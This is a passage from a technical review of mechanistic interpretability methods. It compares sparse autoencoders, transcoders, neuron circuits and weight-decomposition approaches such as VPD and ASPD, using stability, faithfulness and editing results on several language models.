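|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 active features | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.464 | 0.709 |
| 4 active features | 0.068 | 0.024 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| 16 active features | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| 8 on average across a batch | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| 8, with smaller parts of the dictionary also trained to work alone | 0.053 | 0.036 | 0.365 | 0.559 |

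In the main setting, the transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower and its alignment about 53% higher, even though its task is harder.

The testbed somewhat favours transcoders, because the main transcoder has the same form as the MLP and could in principle copy it exactly. Korznikov and colleagues respond that the data also fit the SAE's assumptions exactly, since every output is a sparse sum of vectors from a fixed dictionary. They add that the transcoder still does better than the SAE when its sparsity rule differs from the MLP's.

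This response is only partly convincing. A transcoder with four or 16 active features still selects them by reading the MLP's input along single directions, as the network does to select its neurons. An SAE has to infer the active neurons from their sum, which is difficult with 8,192 overlapping directions in 256 dimensions. Suppose the directions are random and the SAE reads along them. If seven neurons are fully active and an eighth is half as active, a dozen or so inactive neurons will typically have a higher reading than the eighth, so the SAE can select the wrong neurons even if its dictionary contains the right directions.

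Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello demonstrated this failure on synthetic data in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Of the features active in at least one of two separately trained SAEs, 49% were active in both when the SAEs used their own encoders. The share rose to 91% when a slower search algorithm chose the active features from the same dictionaries. So the low alignment of SAEs on the Sparse Transformer may be partly due to their simple encoders rather than to missing information in the MLP's outputs.

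The test gives good evidence that when an MLP consists of a few active, readable units, learning to predict its output recovers them better than learning to compress its output. Ordinary MLPs have thousands of partly active neurons, and their true parts, if they have any, are unknown. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a transcoder may predict an MLP's output through shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar data, and describes a possible remedy, which is to penalize differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. As described earlier, the transcoder features that match no neuron in ordinary models agree poorly with the MLP's Jacobian. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that these features also moved less from their random starting values during training.

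In a second experiment on the Sparse Transformer, Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. About 150 of the original neurons accounted for 80% of what a typical neuron in the smaller MLP represented, so the smaller MLP is polysemantic but has approximately known parts. Training SAEs and transcoders on it would be a more realistic test of whether the transcoder's advantage holds when the network does not have the same form as the transcoder.

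### Whether separate runs find the same dictionary

Researchers can't check an ordinary model's dictionary against known parts, but they can train the dictionary again and compare the results. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary and the same feature activations, apart from the order and signs of the features.

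Only small dictionaries come close to this standard. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found matches for 93% of features between runs that each learned 15 features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share fell from 92% with 512 features to 55% with 32,768. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found that runs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of them. These studies used different models and settings, so dictionary size may not explain the whole decline.

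*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports a far lower share, between 1.1% and 3.9%. It counts two features as a match only if they are each other's closest counterparts and have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This strict rule may not be the main reason for the low share, because Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got almost the same matches whether or not they required a one-to-one pairing. Differences in training could matter more.

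Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and calculated how often each feature reappeared across runs. The average was about 75%, but few features were near it, since many reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features were active less often and more commonly responded to fragments of words. Removing them damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower frequency.

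The individual directions of the unstable features changed between runs, but together the features covered a similar part of the space every time, so they weren't simply noise. This resembles the 2×2 identity matrix in the section on weights, which one can split along any pair of perpendicular axes. In such cases the group may be meaningful while no single feature is. But the unstable features' directions had an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, so two runs would overlap a good deal by chance.

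Even two SAEs with the same dictionary can describe an input using different features. For example, a dictionary might contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the sum of the first two directions and also exactly the sum of the last two. Both descriptions use two features and have no error, so one SAE could use the first pair and the other SAE the second.

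To reduce this ambiguity, Nelson and colleagues allowed negative feature activations, added a penalty that keeps directions used together close to perpendicular, and replaced the encoder with one that refines its answer over five steps. The table shows the effect of adding these changes one after another. "Overlap" is the share of active features that two runs have in common, and "similarity" is the average cosine similarity between matched dictionary directions.

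| SAE | Overlap, synthetic data | Similarity, synthetic data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Similarity, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.113 | 0.606 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.487 | 0.935 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| Penalty added | 0.487 | 0.933 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

On synthetic data, the complete method was almost perfectly stable. The ordinary SAE had a clear disadvantage there because it allowed only positive activations, while the true ones could be negative. On Pythia-160M, however, the complete method had the lowest reconstruction error but was the least stable of the four. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimization is the main remaining obstacle, although real activations may not have a single best sparse description.

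Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability alongside reconstruction error, which would help readers avoid basing an explanation on a feature that another run might not find. But stability can't show that a feature belongs to the model, because all the runs learn from the same activations. If the data lay on a curve that the network ignored, every run might still find the same segments of that curve.

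## Which parts give the smallest faithful circuits?

Researchers can also judge a decomposition by how well its parts explain one behaviour. They look for a circuit, a small set of parts that still produces the behaviour when everything else is ablated. A smaller circuit has fewer parts to interpret. This test works on ordinary language models because it doesn't require knowing the network's true parts.

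### Faithfulness and completeness

Let m measure the behaviour, for example as the score of the correct next word minus the score of a wrong one. Write m(all) for its value in the full model and m(none) for its value when every part is ablated. With m(circuit), only the circuit keeps its natural values, and with m(rest), everything except the circuit does. Then

- faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))
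- completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

Suppose m is 4 in the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated, 3.65 with the circuit alone and 0.85 with the remainder alone. The faithfulness is 3.15 / 3.5 = 0.9 and the completeness is 0.35 / 3.5 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. (Integrated Gradients has an unrelated property that is also called completeness.)

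A completeness of 1 shows that the parts left out of a circuit could do the same job as the circuit. In the earlier example y = min(1, h₁ + h₂), where both units have an activation of 1, h₁ alone gives the full output, so a circuit containing only h₁ has a faithfulness of 1. But h₂ alone also gives the full output, so the circuit's completeness is also 1.

Both measures can miss parts that cancel each other out, because each measure ablates a whole group of parts at once. The six weight components for "The princess lost" passed a test of this kind and then failed an adversarial one. A circuit can also do better than the full model. Korznikov and colleagues note that faithfulness exceeds 1 when the ablated parts, on balance, suppress the answer.

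### Neurons against features on one task

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from SAE features because they considered neurons and attention heads too polysemantic to be useful. Later results seemed to support this choice. When Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, repeated the comparison between features and neurons on the small model Pythia-70M, about 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. But small circuits were not always faithful. According to Shi and colleagues, the circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

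Arora and colleagues argue that such comparisons used the wrong neurons. Earlier work had taken the coordinates of the MLP's output as its baseline, after the output matrix had already mixed the real neurons together. They therefore compared several sites within one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on four kinds of sentence from the benchmark by Marks and colleagues:

- "The parents" (are, not is)
- "The athlete that the managers" (like, not likes)
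- "The athlete that the managers like" (does, not do)
- "The secretaries near the cars" (have, not has)

Each sentence has a counterpart in which the relevant noun changes between singular and plural. For each kind of sentence, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to find circuits and 40 other pairs to test them. They scored every part with Integrated Gradients, moving its activation from its value in the counterpart to that in the original sentence. They then kept the highest-scoring parts and replaced the activations of the others with their averages. They repeated this with different numbers of parts to find how large a circuit has to be.

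They did this for the coordinates of the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, for SAEs at those three sites, and for the coordinates of the MLP activations. Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. They were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits, but a different scoring method, RelP, closed that gap. With RelP, about 200 neurons, out of about 459,000 at each token position, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

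The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism, because the circuit includes only parts at the chosen site. Every attention head keeps running when the researchers ablate the other neurons. This doesn't affect the comparison between MLP activations and MLP outputs, since both leave attention intact. But it makes the comparison with the residual stream less even, because ablating the residual stream also removes what attention wrote to it.

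### Why output coordinates do badly

Suppose one neuron accounts for the whole effect on the verb, and it writes to 100 coordinates of the MLP's output that each contribute equally. A circuit made of neurons needs only that neuron, while a circuit made of output coordinates needs 90 of them to capture 90% of the effect. Rotating the axes of the output could reduce the 90 coordinates to one without changing the network, so the size of a circuit in output coordinates depends partly on an arbitrary choice of axes. Neurons don't have this problem because they form a privileged basis.

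The scores that Arora and colleagues measured fit this explanation. Scores for MLP activations varied more and had more extreme values than those at the other sites, so a few parts could add up to a large effect. High-scoring neurons were also spread fairly evenly over the layers, whereas high-scoring coordinates of MLP outputs were mostly in the last two layers.

Many of the neurons had roles that suit the task. In a circuit for sentences that start like "The secretaries near the cars", neurons in the middle layers responded to whether the subject was singular or plural. They were active at the subject and at the preposition after it. Neurons in the last layers were active at the word before the verb and distinguished verb forms. One was active before forms of "to be" in several languages.

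### How RelP scores a part

RelP, short for relevance patching, changes the gradient in the usual estimate. If Δv is the difference between a part's activation on the original sentence and on its counterpart, the score is

score = Δv · ∂m̃/∂v

where m̃ is the behaviour measured in a simplified copy of the model. The copy produces the same output on the sentence, but its backward pass treats some quantities as constants:

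- the factors that rescale the state before each block
- the attention weights
- the fraction of its input that each nonlinearity lets through

Llama's nonlinearity, SiLU, multiplies its input z by 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Its lowest output is about −0.28, at z = −1.28. The gradient there is zero, so activation times gradient attributes nothing to z. RelP treats the fraction as a constant, fixed at its current value of 0.22, and attributes −1.28 · 0.22 = −0.28 to z. This is exactly what z contributes, since the output would be 0 if z were 0.

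Llama's neurons also multiply two readings of the state, so RelP adds a rule that halves the gradient at each product. This keeps the total credit the same from layer to layer. Without it, credit would double at every MLP along a path. For example, if the readings are x and 3x, their product is 3x². At x = 2, the product and its gradient are both 12, so x times the gradient is 24, twice the product.

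RelP needs one backward pass, while Arora and colleagues used ten for Integrated Gradients. Jafari and colleagues checked RelP against exact interventions on 100 pairs of sentences in which one named person gives something to another. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for ordinary gradient estimates. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs, and when Arora and colleagues tested whole heads and MLPs, RelP had the same average error as an ordinary gradient method.

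With the attention weights frozen, a neuron gets no credit for changing where a later head attends. This could make a circuit larger than necessary, but it can't inflate the reported faithfulness, because Arora and colleagues measured that on the original model.

### Unpaired sentences and other models

Researchers can write a counterpart to each sentence only if they already know what to vary. So Arora and colleagues repeated the search without counterparts, measuring each activation from zero instead. MLP activations again gave considerably smaller circuits than the other choices, and RelP needed fewer neurons than Integrated Gradients. The ranking was the same whether they replaced ablated parts with averages or zeros. The final evaluation still used the counterparts to define the wrong verb form.

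On Gemma 2 2B, circuits of MLP activations were also about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, and Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern. Neurons came close to the SAEs in both models. Using SAEs with about 65,000 features instead of 16,000 on the 2B model made little difference. Neurons may do less well against transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the transcoders in Gemma Scope explained more of a model's output than neurons did with the same number of active parts, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of features did not explain more than neurons.

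A list of neurons also leaves out the connections between them. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed connections. To keep faithfulness above 80%, they needed about 100,000 connections, which is too many to read in a diagram.

Circuit size depends on the model as well as on the choice of parts. Korznikov and colleagues looked for circuits behind 15 individual predictions in the Sparse Transformer, which uses only eight neurons per layer at each token. For 14 of the predictions, they found a circuit of at most 50 neurons with a faithfulness of at least 0.95. The median size of these circuits was 12 neurons.

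### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also tested whether people can interpret a neuron circuit. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Earlier work with cross-layer transcoders had found features for these steps in another model.

For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had a score of at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. This count excludes 12 neurons that the researchers removed because they appeared in every circuit. The researchers used automatically written descriptions to select 23 of the 257 by hand and sort them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

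They then multiplied the activations in each group by a constant between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", in ways that fitted the descriptions. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions.

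These interventions are good evidence that individual neurons can carry steps of the reasoning. They don't test whether the 23 neurons are enough to produce the answer. Choosing a separate constant for each group also made visible effects easier to find.

A further experiment shows why descriptions alone are a poor guide. Across 10,000 addition problems, Arora and colleagues found neurons whose contributions tracked each possible last digit of the sum, but none that tracked its remainder after division by 3 or 7, which ordinary addition doesn't need. The automatic descriptions of these neurons generally mention only a broader context, such as numbers or dates, though some contain indirect clues. For example, the description of one neuron that tracks sums ending in 7 gives 2017 and 1797 as example years.

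### A study with smaller SAE circuits

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ask whether circuits are consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if the same parts matter across examples of a task, and specific if removing it hurts performance on that task more than on others. They tested five models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logical expressions and multiple-choice science questions.

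For each of 1,000 examples per task, the highest-scoring 10% of the parts form a set. The task's circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of these sets. Consistency is the share of an example's set that the task's circuit covers.

Circuits of whole attention heads and MLPs were consistent but not specific. With Integrated Gradients, their median coverage was 88.6%, but removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. Neuron circuits were more specific but less consistent, with a difference of 29.4 points and a median coverage of 3.9%. One reason the larger circuits weren't specific is that whole MLPs take part in almost every task. In Llama 3.2 3B, MLPs made up 14 of the 17 parts shared by all six tasks.

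Li and Subramani also tested SAE features on Gemma 2 2B. The table gives averages over the six tasks, except for necessity, where it gives the range over the four tasks with clear effects. Necessity is the accuracy lost by removing the circuit beyond what is lost by removing a random set of the same size, as a fraction of the original accuracy. (It can slightly exceed 1 if removing random parts happens to raise accuracy.)

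| Measure | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a task's circuit | 226 | 2,242 |
| Share of an example's set that it covers | 17.3% | 9.4% |
| Necessity | 0.57–0.75 | 0.61–1.03 |
| Extra accuracy lost on the circuit's own task | 28.3% | 29.7% |

SAE circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, and removing either kind did similar damage. This seems to contradict the finding that neuron circuits need no more parts than SAE circuits.

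The parts that recur across examples can differ from the parts that produce the answer. In a task where the model names the person who receives an object, removing the 256 features in the circuit left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top 10% of features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from example to example.

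### Why the two results differ

The studies differ in almost every choice that affects circuit size.

| Choice | Arora and colleagues | Li and Subramani |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Subject–verb agreement in fixed templates | Six varied tasks |
| Circuit size | Varied to see when the circuit becomes faithful | Set by a percentage, then reduced to recurring parts |
| One part | A unit at one token position | A unit at all positions |
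| SAEs | Residual stream, attention outputs, MLP outputs | Residual stream |
| SAE error | Can join the circuit as a single part | Always left in place |
| Scoring | Integrated Gradients and RelP | Integrated Gradients, with RelP as a check |
| Main test | Keep the circuit and ablate the rest, and the reverse | Remove the circuit and measure accuracy |

The percentage rule could explain the entire difference in size. Li and Subramani took 10% of all 239,616 neurons, or about 24,000 per example. For SAEs, they took 10% of only the features whose activation differed between the example and its counterpart. About 10,700 to 31,100 features did, which gave sets of about 1,100 to 3,100 per example. The neuron sets therefore started out 8 to 22 times as large as the feature sets, and the final circuits differed by a factor of ten. Comparing the top 1% of neurons with the top 10% of these features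 would be fairer, because the two sets would be similar in size.

The tests also measure different things. Li and Subramani show that removing 226 features does a lot of damage, but not that those features can do the task while the others are ablated. A small set of parts can be necessary without being sufficient, so their result is no evidence about which parts give the smallest faithful circuits.

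The SAE errors complicate both studies. Arora and colleagues count the error as a single part of a circuit, although it is an unexplained vector with thousands of entries. This makes SAE circuits look smaller than they are. Jafari and colleagues' circuits mostly stopped working when they removed the errors of the residual stream SAEs, so such errors can matter a great deal. In Li and Subramani's study, the error stays in place when the features are removed, so the model can still use any information in it. At one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the error contained 53% of the variance. Leaving it in place should make the features look *less* necessary than they are, which strengthens the finding that they are highly necessary.

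The scoring method probably explains a smaller part of the conflict. With Integrated Gradients, Arora and colleagues also found neuron circuits somewhat larger than SAE circuits, and the gap closed only with RelP. Li and Subramani got similar results when they checked their main analysis with RelP, but the percentage rule had already fixed the number of neurons per example, so the check couldn't show whether RelP allows smaller neuron circuits. The choice of method does change which neurons are selected, since the neuron circuits from the two methods shared only 16% of their combined members across Li and Subramani's five models.

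Arora and colleagues' study counts a neuron once for each token position where it appears, which makes neuron circuits look larger. In the circuit for "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron in the 20th layer appears at three positions and counts three times. The study's simple, fixed templates have the opposite effect, because each position has the same role in every sentence and a few neurons can serve all the sentences. Science questions lack this regularity, so a circuit of 200 neurons may not be enough for them.

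The evidence so far supports using MLP activations instead of MLP outputs. It also suggests that neurons and SAE features give circuits of similar size on subject–verb agreement, so it doesn't support a general tenfold advantage for SAE features. Much of the features' advantage in consistency comes from addition, where coverage was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Without addition, the averages are about 12.6% for features and 10.5% for neurons.

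## Can weight decomposition work in large models?

Weight components were missing from the circuit comparisons on Llama and Gemma because VPD has fully decomposed only a four-layer language model, with 28 million weights outside its embeddings. Bushnaq and colleagues called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" when they announced VPD. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, are more cautious, although Sharkey also worked on VPD. They expect that scaling will take vast amounts of compute and that engineers will have no known parts of a large model to guide them.

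Compute may not be the only obstacle. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that a weight matrix can be split in too many ways, and that only the model's activations can determine which split is right. The 2×2 identity matrix described earlier is a simple example. VPD already uses activations to some extent, because it runs the model on text and checks which components it can remove without changing the final output. The disagreement is over whether this check is enough, or whether each component should also match a feature of the model's state.

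### Decomposing one behaviour at a time

Bushnaq and colleagues suggested saving compute by decomposing only the weights that matter for some chosen text. Running VPD on just that text doesn't work well. Suppose the chosen inputs all point along (1, 0), and a component reads along (1, 5) and writes (1, 0). It gives the right output on (1, 0), but on (0, 1) it gives (5, 0), so removing it would have unpredictable effects on other text.

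Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore also train on general text. They give each matrix a catch-all part that contains everything the components don't cover. On the chosen text, an adversary can remove the catch-all, so the components have to produce the output without it. On general text, the catch-all always stays on. The penalty on important components applies to both kinds of text, which moves mechanisms needed only for general text into the catch-all.

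This took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and found 1,638 components that the four-layer model uses for CSS, the language that styles web pages. A model made of only these components had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested.

They also decomposed a 12-layer model on two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". When they swapped the write directions within two pairs of components, the model completed each prompt with the other's abbreviation, and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Training did not reward components for supporting this swap, so the result is good evidence that the components capture the connection between each library and its abbreviation. But the two completions are short memorized strings, and the model is only about the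 size of GPT-2 Small. The method also doesn't explain anything the model does outside the chosen text.

### One sparse code for the state and the weights

Cao and colleagues propose activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which trains an SAE and a set of weight components together. For a matrix W with input x and output y = Wx, and a nearby residual stream state r, it works as follows:

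- An encoder turns r into a sparse code a, with one entry per weight component and about 32 active entries per token.
- A decoder rebuilds the state from the code, giving r̂.
- Component c is on (g_c = 1) if a_c is above zero, and off (g_c = 0) otherwise.
- The components that are on rebuild the matrix's output, ŷ = Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c.

Training minimizes the sum of the two reconstruction errors, ‖y − ŷ‖² + ‖r − r̂‖², after rescaling each by its variance. Each entry of the code is therefore both a feature of the state and a switch for one component. If a_c is 3 and v_c · x is 2, the component writes 2u_c, and the exact value of a_c affects only the reconstruction of the state.

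This can settle how to split the identity matrix. If the code has one feature for (1, 0) and another for (0, 1), only the first component is on when the input is (1, 0), so it has to return (1, 0) by itself, which the diagonal split can't do. But if the code has learned features that describe the data but that the network doesn't use, such as "red square" in the earlier example, the weight components will be wrong in the same way.

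Ideally, Cao and colleagues would measure how removing each feature affects each component, and the reverse. With 36,864 of each, they would have to measure about 1.4 billion pairs at every training step. They avoid this by using a shared code, which means they assume a one-to-one link between features and components rather than test for one.

ASPD also compares outputs at the matrix itself, while VPD's main losses compare the model's final predictions. In a deep model, a component's effect passes through many layers before reaching those predictions, so a local comparison gives a more direct training signal.

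The local loss has a drawback, though. ASPD doesn't require its components to sum to the original weights, or the output to stay the same when any combination of inactive components is removed. ASPD could therefore learn the false decomposition of the identity matrix described earlier, with one component for each of four directions, and still have a local loss of zero. Subtracting the component for (1, 0) from the real matrix would then change the output for the input (1, 1) from (1, 1) to (0, 1), even though that component was inactive for this input. VPD uses random and adversarial masks to prevent such side effects.

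### Why a transcoder is a special case

Suppose each component's switch reads the same direction as the component itself, so that g_c is 1 exactly when v_c · x is positive. Then

g_c (v_c · x) = ReLU(v_c · x), and ŷ = Σ ReLU(v_c · x) u_c

This is a transcoder without biases, trained to imitate one matrix instead of a whole MLP. It does not require a separate reconstruction of the state. Cao and colleagues conclude that a transcoder is a parameter decomposition method. ASPD generalizes the transcoder by letting the switch and the component read different directions from different places in the model.

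That is a loose use of the term "parameter decomposition". If W is the identity, then y = x, and the transcoder is just an SAE for the inputs. For any W, if x ≈ Σ z_c d_c, then Wx ≈ Σ z_c W d_c, so one could reproduce the output by passing an SAE's input directions through W, without learning anything about how the network uses W. A low local loss is therefore weak evidence that the components are the network's mechanisms.

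### The comparison on three models

Cao and colleagues compared ASPD, the transcoder version and VPD on one matrix in each of three models:

- the MLP's input matrix in the first layer of GPT-2 Small
- the MLP's output matrix in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B
- the attention output matrix in a middle layer of Qwen-3-8B

In the intruder test, as in the earlier comparison of VPD with transcoders, a judge model had to pick the odd one out of five texts, so chance is 0.2. The matching test paired each component with the feature it affected most in a separate SAE trained on the matrix's output. A judge then scored from 1 to 3 how similar the component's texts were to the feature's texts. The table gives this score minus the score for random pairs.

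To test edits, they chose an SAE feature, identified the components with the largest estimated effects on that feature, and subtracted them from the matrix. They measured the chosen feature's share of the total change in SAE activations, then divided it by the corresponding share when they removed random components.

| Measure (ASPD / transcoder / VPD) | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
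| Intruder accuracy | 0.68 / 0.54 / 0.37 | 0.62 / 0.29 / 0.20 | 0.57 / 0.60 / 0.22 |
| Matching score | 1.02 / 0.94 / 0.31 | 0.30 / 0.27 / −0.02 | 0.61 / 0.64 / 0.17 |
| Share of change on one target | 0.040 / 0.049 / 0.017 | 0.013 / 0.012 / 0.004 | 0.053 / 0.050 / 0.020 |
| Same, relative to random edits | 3.1 / 3.0 / 0.9 | 2.7 / 4.3 / 0.5 | 6.7 / 2.5 / 0.9 |
| Edits with up to 50 targets, relative to random edits | 2.8 / 2.4 / 0.9 | 1.8 / 4.0 / 0.4 | 11.1 / 2.0 / 0.8 |

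ASPD did better than VPD on every measure in the table. On the two larger models, VPD's components scored close to chance in the intruder test, and its edits were no more localized than random ones. On Gemma, two VPD components had an average of 44% of token types in common, compared with 3% for ASPD.

ASPD's results against transcoders are mixed. Transcoders scored slightly higher on Qwen in the intruder and matching tests, though within the margin of error, and their edits on Gemma were clearly more localized when there were several targets. ASPD's biggest advantage was in the intruder test on Gemma. Cao and colleagues attribute this to ASPD's switches reading the residual stream. A transcoder reads only the matrix's input, which may carry too little information to learn a varied set of components when it comes from inside an MLP or attention block. But the transcoder did well on Qwen's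 attention output matrix, whose input also comes from inside a block.

ASPD's lead over transcoders in editing Qwen is smaller than it looks from the ratios. With either method, about 5% of the change fell on the target feature. The ratios differ because removing random transcoder components was already more localized than removing random ASPD components. Five percent is a lot for one feature out of 36,864, but the other 95% of the change fell on features that the edit was not supposed to affect.

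On Qwen, ASPD's switches also take as input the state *after* attention has added its output. They therefore receive part of what they are supposed to explain, much like an SAE trained on a layer's output. Cao and colleagues chose this site because the matrix's input combines information from many tokens, which the earlier state at one position doesn't contain. This choice makes the components better suited to describing what attention added than to explaining why attention added it.

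### Was it a fair test of VPD?

Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves, so its poor scores could partly reflect their settings. They set the penalty on important components to 0.00001 for all three models, whereas the original experiment used 0.0002 and a larger network to predict importance. The original penalty may not suit a single matrix, since it was chosen for 24 matrices at once. They also tried adjusting the penalty automatically to reach the intended sparsity, but VPD still scored poorly on the larger models.

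VPD improved more in another check, which ignored importance values below 0.1, as the original experiment did. Its intruder score on GPT-2 Small rose from 0.37 to 0.53, about equal to the transcoder's, but barely improved on Gemma (0.22) or Qwen (0.26).

Decomposing a single matrix may put VPD at a disadvantage. Removing part of one matrix in a large model often has little effect on the final output, so a loss on that output can provide little information about how to split the matrix. This supports the argument for a local signal, but it leaves open how well VPD would work if it decomposed all the matrices together. Adding ASPD's local loss to VPD raised its intruder scores only to 0.25 on Gemma and 0.24 on Qwen, so the local signal explains at most a small part of ASPD's lead.

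A different concern is that the edits targeted SAE features, which may favour ASPD and the transcoder over VPD. The SAE, ASPD and the transcoder all learned to rebuild the matrix's output as a sparse sum of directions, with the same target sparsity, while VPD learned to preserve the model's predictions. A VPD component that affects many SAE features at once would fail this test even if it had one clear role in the model's behaviour. The evaluation used a separately trained SAE so that ASPD wasn't scored against its own features, but that SAE still shares ASPD's and the transcoder's assumption that the output is a sparse sum of directions.

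The VPD team does not seem to have replied to the comparison. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, by one of its members, describes an edit judged by behaviour instead. Rescaling a single component of the original four-layer model reduced its predictions of German text to chance, with little damage to English, French or Spanish. Predictions of Italian also got worse, apparently because the component wasn't purely German. This shows that VPD components can support specific edits where the decomposition works, but it provides no evidence about larger models. The write-up also explains that a matching test with SAEs is hard to design because an SAE's directions are not parts of the weights, so there is no obvious equivalent edit.

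Cao and colleagues also tested transcoders under VPD's requirements. On Qwen, a penalty for components that don't sum to the original matrix lowered the intruder score from 0.60 to 0.36. Requiring the output to stay close to the original when components are randomly removed lowered it to 0.22. Poorly chosen loss weights may explain the lower scores, but transcoder features may also be easier to read partly because they don't have to be real parts of the matrix. Cao and colleagues did not add these requirements to ASPD, but they accept that robustness to removal could still be valuable.

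### From one matrix to a whole model

The results on Gemma and Qwen each cover one matrix out of a few hundred. Cao and colleagues decomposed only one complete model with ASPD, GPT-2 Small. They split its 72 attention and MLP matrices into 442,368 components, of which about 2,300 are active per token, compared with about 205 in the smaller model decomposed with VPD.

They used this decomposition to study how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads involved. In one of these heads, a query component for names and a key component for tokens that follow names made the second "John" attend to "went", the word after the first "John". Subtracting the pair from the weights suppressed this attention. In a later head, the final "to" attends to the second "John", and subtracting another pair suppressed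 that attention.

These interventions support the roles that Cao and colleagues assigned to the components. But the interventions followed a known map of the circuit, and they did not test whether those components are enough to produce "Mary". Some components were also broader than expected. For example, the decomposition had components for tokens after names in general, but none for "the token after John".

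### Reading the weights between transcoder features

A cheaper way to use weights in larger models is to start from existing transcoders and the fixed connections between their features, d_i · e_j. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use these connections to describe features automatically. Their method, WeightLens, has three steps:

- Multiply the direction that a feature reads by every token's embedding, and keep the tokens with unusually strong connections. Do the same for the direction it writes and the output vocabulary.
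- Find earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one, and add the tokens that describe them to the list of candidates.
- Run the candidate input tokens through the model, and keep only those that activate the feature.

"Unusually strong" means at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations above average for tokens, depending on the model, and at least 3 for earlier features. The last step is necessary because some connections will pass by chance. If the connections from a transcoder with 16,384 features were normally distributed noise, about 22 of them would be more than three standard deviations above average.

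Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested WeightLens on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, its descriptions were as good as or better than those from methods that show activating texts to a language model. WeightLens needs neither a text dataset nor a language model to write the descriptions, although training the transcoders it uses requires activations from a large amount of text.

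It works much less well for features that depend on context, because no single token activates them reliably. Golimblevskaia and colleagues built a companion method, CircuitLens, for these features. It runs the model on real text, finds which earlier tokens contributed to a feature through attention, and groups texts that activated the feature through similar circuits. Although they had a transcoder's fixed connections, they still needed activations to find out which connections the model uses. This supports Cao and colleagues' general point, but not their specific choice of a shared code.

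### Different tools for different parts

The best object to decompose may depend on the part of the network. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that researchers will use several tools, just as biologists use several types of microscope.

For the residual stream, Balsam expects something like a block-sparse featurizer. This is an SAE in which each feature has a short vector of values instead of a single number:

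x̂ = Σ D_k z_k

Here z_k is the short vector for feature k, D_k holds a few directions, and only a few features are active at once. If a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, one feature with two values can describe the whole circle. An ordinary SAE might need a separate feature for each day.

Balsam considers MLPs fairly easy to interpret because they are already quite sparse. Balsam expects attention to be interpreted with parameter decomposition, which has worked better there than anything else Balsam has seen.

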